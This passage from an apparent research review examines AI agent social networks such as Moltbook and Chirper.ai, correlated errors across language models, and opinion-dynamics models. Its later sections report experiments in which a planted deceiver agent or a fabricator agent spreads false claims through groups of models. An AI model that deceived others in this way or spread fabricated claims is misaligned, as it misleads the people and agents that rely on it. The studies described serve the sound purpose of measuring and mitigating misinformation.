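|---|---|---|
| Ties between the camps, relative to the number expected by chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Ties within a camp, relative to the number expected by chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| One-sidedness of an agent's ties, which the study calls polarisation | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents cluster less by camp than people do but are more polarised. The unequal sizes of the camps can explain most of the high polarisation score. If the measure runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for ties to only one side, an agent whose contacts matched the population would score 0.844 − 0.156, or about 0.69. The human networks used for comparison probably had camps of more equal size.

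The other measures are hard to reconcile. If ties between the camps were 0.34 times as common as chance would predict, assortativity calculated with the same chance level should be 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, not 0.13. Both 0.34 and 0.13 could be correct if the chance level used for 0.34 accounts only for the number of agents in each camp, while the one used for 0.13 also accounts for how many ties they have. Liberal agents would then need about three times as many ties each as conservative ones. In that case, ties between the camps would be rare mainly because conservative agents had few ties of any kind, and there would be little political sorting.

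Agents were more clearly divided in their opinions of humans. GPT-4o mini rated each post that mentioned humans as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the agents' average ratings formed two peaks near the extremes. However, an agent with only one such post can only average −1, 0 or +1, so agents that rarely discussed humans could have added to the peaks. Only 91 agents used the hashtag #KillAllHumans, compared with 1,833 that used #AIRights.

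### Comments without lasting influence

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook from its launch to 8 February 2026. In those twelve days, 38,830 authors wrote 290,251 posts, which received about 1.8 million comments.

Li and colleagues found that the topics agents posted about settled within days. They represented posts as lists of numbers and averaged them by day, and the daily averages soon became almost identical, although individual posts remained very different. A stable average doesn't require agents to influence one another, because the average of thousands of posts hardly changes as long as the mix of topics stays the same.

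Li and colleagues tested influence by comparing an agent's 20 posts before it commented on another agent's post with its 20 posts afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on, and the results were similar to those for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. Popularity had no visible effect either. An agent's next ten posts were no closer to its best-rated recent posts than to its worst-rated ones.

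The test covers unusually active agents. If both windows have to be full, an agent needs at least 40 posts in twelve days, whereas the average author wrote about 7.5. Li and colleagues also found that the more an agent posted, the less its content changed. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments, so if they also posted enough to qualify, an average over comments would mostly reflect accounts like these. An agent could also change its mind about a topic while continuing to post about it, and the similarity between its posts might barely change.

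Li and colleagues also report that Moltbook did not collapse into an echo chamber. They measured how similar each post was to the ten most similar posts of the same day. This similarity rose during the first three days and then stayed level, so posts weren't crowding into ever narrower topics. But the test doesn't measure who talks to whom or whether they agree, so Moltbook could still have echo chambers in the sense of like-minded, segregated clusters. Two hostile camps that never exchanged a message would pass the test if each kept posting about the same range of subjects.

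### Communities and copying on Moltbook

Other researchers did find communities there. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports high modularity, with communities of fairly similar size. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes agents developing tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days.

Agents in these communities had little conversation with each other. Zhang and colleagues found reciprocity of only 4.1% over nine days. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, measured 19.7% over the first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. On Chirper.ai, 42.8% of follow ties were mutual, although following an account takes less effort than replying to it. If agents rarely reply to each other, a community can be clearly separate in the network even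 if its members do little to strengthen each other's opinions.

There is also evidence that agents follow trends. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of viral templates, and Li and colleagues found that minting joke cryptocurrencies spread to thousands of posts. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of the posts receiving 96.64% of the upvotes in a study by Wang and colleagues cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers over 4 million posts, finds many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities.

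Before their analysis, Li and colleagues removed identical posts that appeared more than 1,000 times. This sensibly excludes spam, but it also removes the most obvious form of copying, which may partly explain why they found so little influence. However, much of the copying may have come from bot operators rather than from agents responding to what they read. Ning Li traced 32% of all comments in his data to four accounts, whose share fell sharply after the platform intervened. He also examined six viral phenomena, including the religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

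### How the findings can fit together

Agents can form ties around shared topics without influencing each other. An agent used for programming will probably comment in programming submolts, and an agent instructed to discuss philosophy will comment elsewhere. This would divide the network into communities even if no agent changed what it posts. High modularity is therefore compatible with the lack of influence that Li and colleagues report. On Chirper.ai, too, homophily could result from backstories that give agents different interests, although homophily among agents without backstories needs another explanation.

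The studies also measure influence over different periods. Li and colleagues looked at the effect of a single comment on an agent's next 20 posts. Hashemi and Macy looked at pairs that stayed connected for up to a year, during which an agent could see a contact's posts many times. An effect too small to detect after one comment could add up over months. Communities can form sooner, however. He, Wallis and colleagues found them in data that, according to Hashemi and Macy, cover only the first 24 days of Chirper.ai.

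Influence on Moltbook may also be real but brief. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) argues that agents respond to whatever is in their current context and keep no lasting memory of their social contacts. An agent could then adapt to a post while answering it and return to its usual subjects at the next heartbeat. Ning Li found that the features of a post faded quickly in replies, with half-lives of 0.58 reply levels in threads started by people and 0.72 in autonomous ones. If the decay rate is constant, about 30% and 38% of these features remain after one level of replies.

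It's unclear whether memory explains the difference between the platforms, because the papers contradict each other about whether Chirper.ai's agents have it. Li and colleagues list Moltbook's agents as having memory and Chirper.ai's as having none. Hashemi and Macy describe Chirper.ai's agents as remembering their own posts and actions, which might make them more consistent but wouldn't necessarily record what others had told them.

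Agents also meet each other differently on the two platforms. Chirper.ai's agents can build lasting lists of accounts they follow. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents on Moltbook came from browsing new posts, which gives agents a changing mix of strangers. In the simulations by Piao and colleagues, camps depended on agents keeping like-minded contacts and replacing others. Moltbook's feed seems to give agents less opportunity to do this. No study has changed the feed or the memory on either platform to test these explanations.

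### Cause, human involvement and accuracy

Without an experiment, it is very hard to separate influence from shared interests. Suppose two agents follow each other, their owners both trade cryptocurrency, and both agents post about a price jump on the same day. One may have influenced the other, or both may have reacted to the news or to their owners. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis of Moltbook, cites an older paper on this problem, "Homophily and contagion are generically confounded in observational social network studies". Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive, not causal, and *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) states that reply links show only association.

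It is also unclear how many Moltbook posts people steered. Ning Li's percentages count authors, not posts, and leave out authors with fewer than five posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that every account was non-human. The most prolific account in its data published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about 425 a day. That rate suggests automation, but not necessarily an agent deciding what to write, since a simple script could post the same advertisement all day.

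Accuracy is the largest gap in this research. Nobody appears to have published a fact-check of a sample of Moltbook posts, and Hashemi and Macy did not check the claims in their Chirper.ai data. They call some popular topics, such as Yellowstone Park, "hallucinations" because agents used a familiar subject in ways of their own, but they based this on a comparison of topics, which doesn't show what share of the posts was false. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) studies political propaganda, but identifying propaganda doesn't measure accuracy, because a manipulative post can be factually correct.

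The closest thing to a test with a ground truth is a small study by Li and colleagues, who published 45 posts in different submolts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 posts received any comments, and only five of those received comments that named a user or post. The references were valid in just one case. This suggests that agents readily invent things when asked about their own platform, but five posts are far too few to estimate an error rate. The study also did not compare isolated communities with well-connected ones.

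To test whether clustering makes posts less accurate, researchers would have to check claims from many communities and compare each community's accuracy with how much it hears from outside. They would also need to compare communities that discuss similar subjects. "Conspiracy Theory" was among the most popular topics on Chirper.ai, and a community devoted to it would probably make many inaccurate claims however much it heard from outside.

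## What theory and studies of people predict for accuracy in divided groups

The platform studies don't establish whether clustered agents post more falsehoods, but we can calculate how clustering should affect a group's accuracy under stated assumptions. The oldest such calculation is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right more often than not, and that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and in a large enough group it is almost certain to be right.

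### Nine agents and one question

If nine agents are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability 0.733. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right (0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010).

Now suppose the agents form three clusters of three, and the members of each cluster all give one member's answer when they vote. The nine votes then contain only three independent judgements. The majority is right if at least two of the three copied agents are right, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If all nine votes copy the same agent, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as that agent alone.

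Clusters can also decide by an honest majority vote of their own members. Each cluster is then right 64.8% of the time, and a vote of the three clusters is right 71.6% of the time. This is slightly below 73.3% because each cluster reports only its verdict, not its margin. For example, if five of the nine agents are right, but three of those five share a cluster and the other two are in separate clusters, two of the three clusters vote for the wrong answer.

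| How the agents reach their answers | Vote of the whole group | Reader who hears one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All answer independently | 73.3% | 64.8% (any three agents) |
| Each cluster adopts its own majority | 71.6% | 64.8% |
| Each cluster copies one member | 64.8% | 60% |
| All nine copy one agent | 60% | 60% |
| All nine share their answers and adopt the majority | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Most of the damage to the group's vote comes from copying. When clusters pool their members' judgements, the vote loses less than two percentage points of accuracy, although a reader who hears from only one cluster loses much more. Full consensus is the best outcome when the agents reach it by pooling all nine judgements, and the worst when they all copy one agent. A group divided into three clusters of copiers is more accurate than a group in which everyone has copied the same agent.

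Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel's answers look the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. By their formula, nine independent agents that are each right 60% of the time are unanimous in only about 1% of cases, and right in 97.5% of those. Nine copies of one such agent are always unanimous and are right 60% of the time.

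Visible disagreement is equally easy to misread, because agents who judge independently and imperfectly will often split. Sasahara and colleagues also calculate that the nine independent agents would have at least two votes on each side 93% of the time, so the group would look divided far more often than its majority would be right.

Independence instead makes the majority less accurate if each agent is wrong more often than right, as may happen on a question with a tempting wrong answer. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 26.7% of the time with nine independent agents, 35.2% with three clusters of copiers, and 40% with nine copies of one agent.

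### How independent language models' errors are

Language models share much of their training text, so their errors could be correlated even if they never exchange a message. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

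Kohli recorded each model's errors and calculated the correlation between every pair of models, which averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. The formula gives exactly 3 for the three clusters of copiers, because a quarter of all pairs are in the same cluster and agree completely, while the rest are independent. By this measure, nine models that never communicated had less independent information than nine agents that copied each other in clusters.

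The majority vote of Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time. He estimates that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. On two other datasets, the majority vote was less accurate than the best single model (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%).

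Under an approximation from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which treats a correlated group as a smaller independent one, such a correlation would reduce the nine agents in the example to 2.18 effective votes. With an individual accuracy of 0.6, the majority would be right about 62% of the time instead of 73%. Adding agents would hardly help, because n_eff can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes here, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares this situation to an "echo chamber", although it can arise without the agents hearing each other.

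Other measurements point the same way:

| Study | Material | Agreement between models' errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer in 60% of cases where both models err | 33% if wrong answers were random |
| Kim and colleagues, second dataset | 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% if random |
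| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 3 models, 568 forecasting questions | Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 | Typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models, legal questions | Same wrong answer 87% of the time | Not given |

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and the majority on only 84.3%. On about 14% of the questions, then, the majority was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

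Some of this agreement has ordinary causes. People also choose the same attractive wrong options, so random choice is a weak baseline. Mistakes in an answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors. This could partly explain the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even if different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. Kohli's human annotators were not fully independent either, but their effective number of votes, between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets, was still about twice that of the models.

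Most of the populations in earlier sections consisted of copies of a single model. Their errors are probably at least as correlated as those of different models, except where personas, memories or random sampling create differences. Clustering therefore removes little independent evidence. Agreement between separate clusters is also only weak evidence that their answer is true.

### A true value that attracts some agents

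The jury theorem describes a single vote. To study accuracy over time, Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added a true value T to their bounded-confidence model. Each agent now gives some weight α to the truth and the rest to the average of the opinions within its threshold:

x_i(t + 1) = α_i T + (1 − α_i) × (average opinion within ε of x_i(t))

An agent with α above zero is a truth seeker. The weight α stands for any way of learning about the world directly, such as observation or measurement.

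Suppose three agents hold the opinion 0.2, three hold 0.8, and agents listen only to opinions within 0.25 of their own, so neither camp listens to the other. The truth is 0.2. If every agent gives the truth a weight of 0.1, the upper camp moves from 0.8 to 0.74, then to 0.686, and its error shrinks by a tenth each round. After nine rounds the camps are close enough to listen to each other, and both end at 0.2. Hegselmann and Krause's "funnel theorem" shows more generally that, under rather weak conditions, a group reaches consensus on the truth if all its members give it even a tiny weight.

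If only the lower camp seeks the truth, the upper camp stays at 0.8 forever, because it doesn't observe the truth and the division keeps it from listening to anyone who does. But with the earlier starting positions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, three truth seekers at the lower end would gradually bring all six agents to 0.2. In a second theorem, Hegselmann and Krause show that, under certain conditions, even a single truth seeker can lead everyone to the truth.

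*On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that, under mild assumptions, all truth seekers in this model converge to the truth even when other agents distract them. But the result relies on truth seekers being continually pulled towards the truth. *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* examines a version where access to the truth is more restricted, and raising the share of truth seekers does little to help the population find it.

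### Honest evidence and distrust

People usually have to infer the truth from tests, some of which mislead them, and decide how much to trust other people's results. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models a community of scientists who do this. Each scientist chooses between a familiar action A, which succeeds half the time, and a newer action B, which is slightly better. Each assigns a probability to B being better. In every round, those whose probability is above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, and everyone sees the results. Those below 0.5 use A, which produces no new information.

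The scientists discount results from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. A parameter m sets how fast trust falls with the difference in belief, and once the difference reaches 1/m, a scientist ignores the other's results. Nobody lies or holds back data, and everyone wants to find the better action.

In an example from the paper, one scientist believes in B with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3. B succeeds 60% of the time, and the first scientist sees seven successes in ten tries, which raises her belief to 0.88. The second would move to 0.68 with full trust, but discounts the result and reaches only 0.45. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43.

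In this example m works out at about 2, so scientists stop listening at a difference of 0.5. A somewhat more sceptical colleague who started at 0.2 would move only to 0.27 after the same result, and would then be 0.61 away from the first scientist, too far to keep listening. With full trust, the same evidence would have moved this colleague to 0.56, enough to start trying B.

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 scientists, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. Without distrust, every run ended in consensus, usually on the right answer. Across all settings, 40% of runs ended in true consensus, 10% in false consensus and 50% in lasting division. They caution against taking these figures too seriously, since the shares depend on which settings they chose, and even one permanent dissenter counts as division. The trend is more informative, with more scientists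 ending up with the false belief as distrust increases. The outcome is usually worse still if scientists treat evidence from a colleague whose beliefs are far from their own as a reason to believe the opposite.

All scientists in this model see all the data, so the division doesn't depend on a segregated network. The model is therefore relevant to agents that read their opponents' posts and dismiss them. But distrust is harmful in the model partly because every source is honest. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a related model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent always produces biased results and the others do better if they can learn to ignore it.

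### Imitation without distrust

*Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field* (Niu, 2026) shows that errors can survive even if agents trust their neighbours and constantly receive correct information. An opinion in Niu's model is a direction, like the hand of a clock, and the factual answer is twelve o'clock. An opinion counts as wrong if it points into the lower half of the dial. Three forces turn the hand, one towards the fact, one towards the agent's own fixed preference and one towards its neighbours' opinions.

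In one simulation, twelve agents start at random directions, eight of them wrong. The fact pulls on each agent with strength 1 and the preferences with strength 0.75, so all twelve end up right if left alone. When the same agents are placed in a ring and imitate their two neighbours with strength 3, two remain wrong indefinitely.

The reason is clearest when the starting opinions go once around the dial as you go around the ring, with neighbouring agents one hour apart. Each agent roughly agrees with both neighbours, although agents on opposite sides of the ring hold opposite opinions. A wrong agent that turned towards twelve o'clock would move further from one neighbour's opinion. Niu proves that strong enough imitation keeps this pattern in place, even though having every opinion on the factual side would fit all three forces better overall.

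This proves that errors can last, but gives little indication of how often they do. With the same strengths, only two of eight random sets of preferences on the ring kept any errors. When only about a tenth of starting opinions were wrong, Niu found no lasting errors at any setting where isolated agents would correct themselves. The locked pattern also becomes unstable if opinions can vary in a third dimension, because they can then tilt out of the plane and come together. The sentences in the flower experiment were represented in 768 dimensions, so this kind of locking may be much rarer among language models.

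Separate communities are also not necessarily bad for accuracy in the model. In a further comparison, Niu made the preferences stronger than the fact, so that some agents would be wrong even alone. At one matched level of imitation, an average of 13.5% of opinions ended up wrong in the ring, compared with none in two tightly knit communities of six joined by a single link.

Niu proposes testing the theory on language models. Researchers would first convert matched true and false statements into lists of numbers and check whether a single direction separates them, including for statements not used to find it. Agents with a recorded preference would then receive factual evidence, once in isolation and once while exchanging messages on a fixed network. This would mainly test whether errors that disappear in isolation persist when the agents interact. Few of the experiments in earlier sections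 made this comparison. A single direction may be too crude a measure because, as Niu acknowledges, one statement can contain both true and false claims.

### Why separation might help

*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) varied how many colleagues' results each scientist sees, using the model that O'Connor and Weatherall later adapted by adding distrust. In some settings, communities were more reliable when their members saw fewer of each other's results, but they took longer to settle on a view.

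The advantage arises because nobody learns about B unless someone tries it. Imagine three scientists with beliefs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. Each tries B ten times, and they see three, five and five successes. If they share everything, they have 13 successes in 30 tries, and their beliefs fall to 0.19, 0.23 and 0.27. All three give up on B, so they get no more results that could correct the mistake. If they work separately, only the first scientist gives up. The other two have seen five successes in ten, which is no evidence either way when the two possible success rates are 40% and 60%, so they keep trying B and will probably find out that it's better.

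Zollman (2009) illustrates the danger with the history of peptic ulcers. Researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers in the 1950s, and it took about three decades for the idea to return and prove correct. He concludes that some diversity benefits a community, but that it has to be temporary. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he notes that limited communication and extreme starting beliefs can each preserve useful diversity, but both together make it too stable and leave the community worse off than either would alone.

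Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran such models over a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of fewer links is not robust. It appears mainly when learning is difficult, with few scientists, few trials and two actions that are nearly equally good. For example, if the three scientists each make ten tries and share the results, there is about a 10% chance that bad luck makes all of them give up on B in the first round. With a hundred tries each, the chance is far below one in a thousand, so separating them would prevent almost no such failures and would still slow them down. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) likewise notes that mechanisms for preserving diversity can delay agreement on a theory that works.

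These models therefore support temporary separation when evidence is scarce and noisy, but not keeping two camps apart once good evidence exists. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, the false belief survives because of that continued separation.

### Partisans and Wikipedia editors

Experiments suggest that people in like-minded groups don't always make each other less accurate. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, ran two online experiments with American Democrats and Republicans. Participants estimated figures on which the parties tend to differ, such as unemployment. Each group had 35 members, all from the same party, and each member had four contacts. Everyone first answered alone, then twice saw the average of their contacts' answers and could revise their own. Control groups had the same opportunities to revise but saw nobody else's answers.

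The estimates of these one-party groups became more accurate, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank. Polarisation theories would instead predict that such groups drift further from the truth.

Such an improvement is possible because accurate people tend to revise their answers less. Suppose the true figure is 10 and four people say 10, 12, 18 and 20, for an average of 15. If the first two keep their answers and the others move halfway to the average, the new answers are 10, 12, 16.5 and 17.5, and the average falls to 14. If all four had moved halfway, the average would have stayed at 15. So exchanging answers can reduce even an error that the whole group shares, if the members closest to the truth revise their answers least.

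The participants saw only numbers, not arguments, and couldn't choose or drop their contacts. The experiments also compared people who communicated within one-party groups to people who didn't communicate, so they don't show whether mixed groups would have done better.

*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. The study inferred each editor's political leaning from whether they contributed mostly to liberal or conservative articles, and a survey confirmed that this matched the party editors identified with. Articles with a balanced mix of liberal and conservative editors were of higher quality than those with one-sided teams. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in the other two fields.

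These findings are observational. Important articles attract editors from both sides and also receive more work, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. The quality ratings reflect features such as coverage, structure and references, so they measure completeness more than accuracy. Mixed teams also argued at greater length on the articles' discussion pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies. Opposing views may have helped only because the site has rules for settling disputes, including a requirement to cite sources.

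### Assumptions that may fail for language models

The arguments for separation and the optimistic results on people both assume that group members know different things. A Democrat and a Republican have read different newspapers and met different people. But two agents with opposite political personas may run on the same model, and then they argue for different sides with the same knowledge. A balanced team of such agents could reproduce the debates that Shi and colleagues observed while all its members miss the same facts.

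Scientists in Zollman's model also collect new data in every round. Most of the agents in earlier sections only exchanged text, so a claim could circulate for hundreds of messages without anyone testing it. Separating such agents into clusters preserves their different initial guesses, but no cluster can find out whether its guess was right. Agents that can search for documents or run calculations are more like Zollman's scientists, as long as they do so independently.

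The improvement among partisans depends on accurate members changing their answers less than inaccurate ones. Language models might not behave this way. In the debates about the Ship of Theseus, agents running on one Llama model accepted nearly every argument they heard. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, placed language models in networks alongside agents that follow a numerical rule, and found that the language models' opinions converged largely because the models gave up their own positions. The study did not measure accuracy. If correct agents give way as easily as incorrect ones, discussion would make answers more alike without moving their average towards the truth.

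An agent also needs to know how many independent sources its information comes from. Five contacts that repeat one post provide one piece of evidence, and an agent that counts five will become too confident. In experiments that Sasahara and colleagues cite, both individuals and small groups often made this mistake, treating correlated signals as independent. The risk is greater on a platform like Moltbook, where many messages are copies.

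Fixed personas create the opposite problem. An agent whose prompt repeats a strong opinion every round is like a scientist who starts with an extreme belief, except that no amount of evidence changes the prompt. Putting such agents into segregated clusters combines extreme beliefs with limited communication, a combination Zollman warned against.

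## Experiments on how false claims spread and persist among agents

The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model share only honest results, and false beliefs survive because some scientists stop listening to others. Language models can also adopt false beliefs by accepting what other agents tell them too readily. In the experiments below, researchers gave some agents false or misleading information and measured how many others repeated it. The correct answers were known, but only one experiment included a segregated network, so the results mostly show how errors spread among agents in general and provide little evidence about the added effect of clustering.

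### One false witness among five

In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. No agent saw every move. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, then moves to a blue box, to a green bottle and back to the pantry. Amelia and Ella know about the first move, Mason about the second, Hannah about the second and third, and Lucas about the third. Lucas can't tell whether the turnip moved again, but the group has enough information to work out that it is in the pantry, even without Hannah.

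Each agent first votes privately, based only on what it saw. The agents then exchange reports, vote again and hold three rounds of public discussion, with a private vote after each. They can also vote "unknown". Yan and colleagues ran two versions of 120 such stories on each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. In one version, all five agents are honest, and in the other, an agent that saw the last move gives a false account of it. Hannah, for example, claims that the turnip later went back to the green bottle.

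The table leaves out this agent in both versions. A majority means at least three of the other four.

| Result after the last round | All honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the true location | 75.0% | 24.4% |
| Groups with a majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Groups with a majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| Groups without consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

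Honest agents pooled their information fairly well. Before they heard from each other, more than 75% of votes were "unknown", and no group had a majority for the truth. With one deceiver in the group, the share of votes for the truth was 50.6 percentage points lower than without one. Most of the damage came as soon as the agents read the false testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then made majorities for the truth 10.8 percentage points more common in the honest groups. In the deceived groups, it mainly led uncertain agents to agree on the false location.

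Grok-4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied, with votes for the truth falling by 63.8 points. Its agents often voted "unknown", while DeepSeek's wrong votes went mostly to the false location. The lie raised the share of votes for that location by 44.0 points for GPT-5.5, 44.4 for DeepSeek and 37.9 for Grok, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. All three models ran with little or no reasoning effort, so they might do better with more.

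The fall in votes for the truth also overstates how badly the agents reasoned. Yan and colleagues designed the stories so that, once the lie is told, the testimony fits both an ending in which the deceiver is unreliable and one in which the honest witness is. The prompt warns that one participant may be unreliable but doesn't identify which one, so an agent has good reason to vote "unknown".

Votes for the false location measure error better, but some of them are understandable. Hannah's extra move doesn't contradict anything Lucas saw, so an agent that trusts everyone would choose the green bottle. This may be why lies that added a move did more damage than the other two kinds tested, which were about when the deceiver was watching or when it received a report.

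### What honest agents keep repeating

The three agents that had not seen the last move cited the honest witness's testimony about as often as the deceiver's. But the share of their statements endorsing the location the deceiver gave rose to 70.7%, while the share endorsing the one the honest witness gave fell slightly to 25.4%.

Yan and colleagues also traced each statement to the testimony it rested on, directly or through earlier messages. Among agents that relied only on the true testimony in the first round of discussion, 83% had also picked up the false one by the second, while only 38% of those that started with the false testimony picked up the true one. Even among agents that had picked up both, fewer than 45% voted for the truth.

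In a further experiment with GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues removed the deceiver before the discussion to test whether it had to keep talking to mislead the group. When it left without giving any testimony, 93 of the 120 groups reached a majority for the truth. When it left false testimony behind, about 37 did, close to the result when it stayed. In the last round, 273 honest agents across these groups still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed the location it gave. This is strong evidence that one false statement can cause most of the harm by itself, because the groups differed only in what the deceiver said before leaving.

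Groups became more cautious when three observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the truth fell too. Yan and colleagues conclude that observers limit the risk without correcting the error. However, the testimony fits two endings, so the extra uncertainty may be an improvement in reasoning.

All agents read the same public discussion, so the network was not segregated. The experiment therefore shows a way for error to spread but does not show an effect of clustering. Clustering could protect agents from hearing the false testimony, but it could also keep them from facts they need. To locate the turnip without Hannah, for instance, the group has to combine what Lucas and Mason know with what either Amelia or Ella knows.

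### A fabricated claim that returns through search

Agents on the open internet can also find each other's claims through search. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private memory and access to a shared, simulated web. In each run, one agent, the "fabricator", promotes a false claim to five honest agents. The 540 claims concern things that don't exist, such as invented products, and range from highly plausible to impossible.

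The fabricator publishes an article supporting the claim before the honest agents begin. In each of the following ten rounds, every agent searches the web for the claim and sees the top three results, messages from its contacts and its own notes. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain. An honest agent that accepts the claim publishes a supporting article, which others can find in the next round.

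One run with GPT-5.5 shows how this can change an agent's mind. In the first round, an honest agent found the fabricator's article and two genuine pages about other products, and decided that the evidence was insufficient. In the second round, all three results supported the claim, but two were by honest agents that had just accepted it. A contact had also accepted it. All four apparent sources went back to the fabricator, but the agent accepted the claim and published its own article.

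When Yu and colleagues asked the models about the claims without messages or search results, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. The table shows the average share of honest agents that accepted a claim after ten rounds, for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Everyone connected | Tree | Two communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
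| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

The two-community layout is the segregated network mentioned above, with the fabricator in one community. For most models, it made almost no difference to how many agents accepted the claims, but for Claude Opus 5, acceptance was 13.5 points lower than in the fully connected network.

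This is a weak test of clustering, however, because only the messages were segregated. Both communities searched the same web, and search affected acceptance far more than messages did. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85.0% when agents could only search and 27.5% when they could only exchange messages. Dividing the message network could therefore offer little protection. A stronger test would also give each community its own search results.

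The layout did affect speed. Among the Qwen models, the last switch to acceptance came after an average of 3.7 rounds with two communities and 5.1 rounds when all agents were connected to each other. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more contacts receive more conflicting messages, which delays acceptance.

The claims spread even when honest agents did not republish them. Acceptance with Qwen3-8B was 83.1% when honest agents published nothing, compared with 84.4% when they did publish. The fabricator added a new article every round, so the web still contained plenty of support for the claims. In a separate test without interaction, the model accepted 88.1% of the claims when only one of ten search results supported each claim.

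Some of these errors are easy to understand. The genuine pages never mention the invented thing, so nothing in the search results contradicts the claim. A person might also believe in an ordinary-sounding product after reading one article about it. Errors on the impossible claims are harder to excuse. The Qwen models accepted 82.4% of these, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible claims.

Larger models were not reliably more sceptical. Average acceptance rose from 85.0% for Qwen3-8B to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. But in the main experiment the fabricator ran on the same model as the honest agents, so a more capable model may also have written more convincing articles. In a test on 100 claims with a Qwen3-8B fabricator, Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10.0% and GPT-5.5 agents 30.6%, both well below their rates in the main experiment.

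### After the fabricator stops

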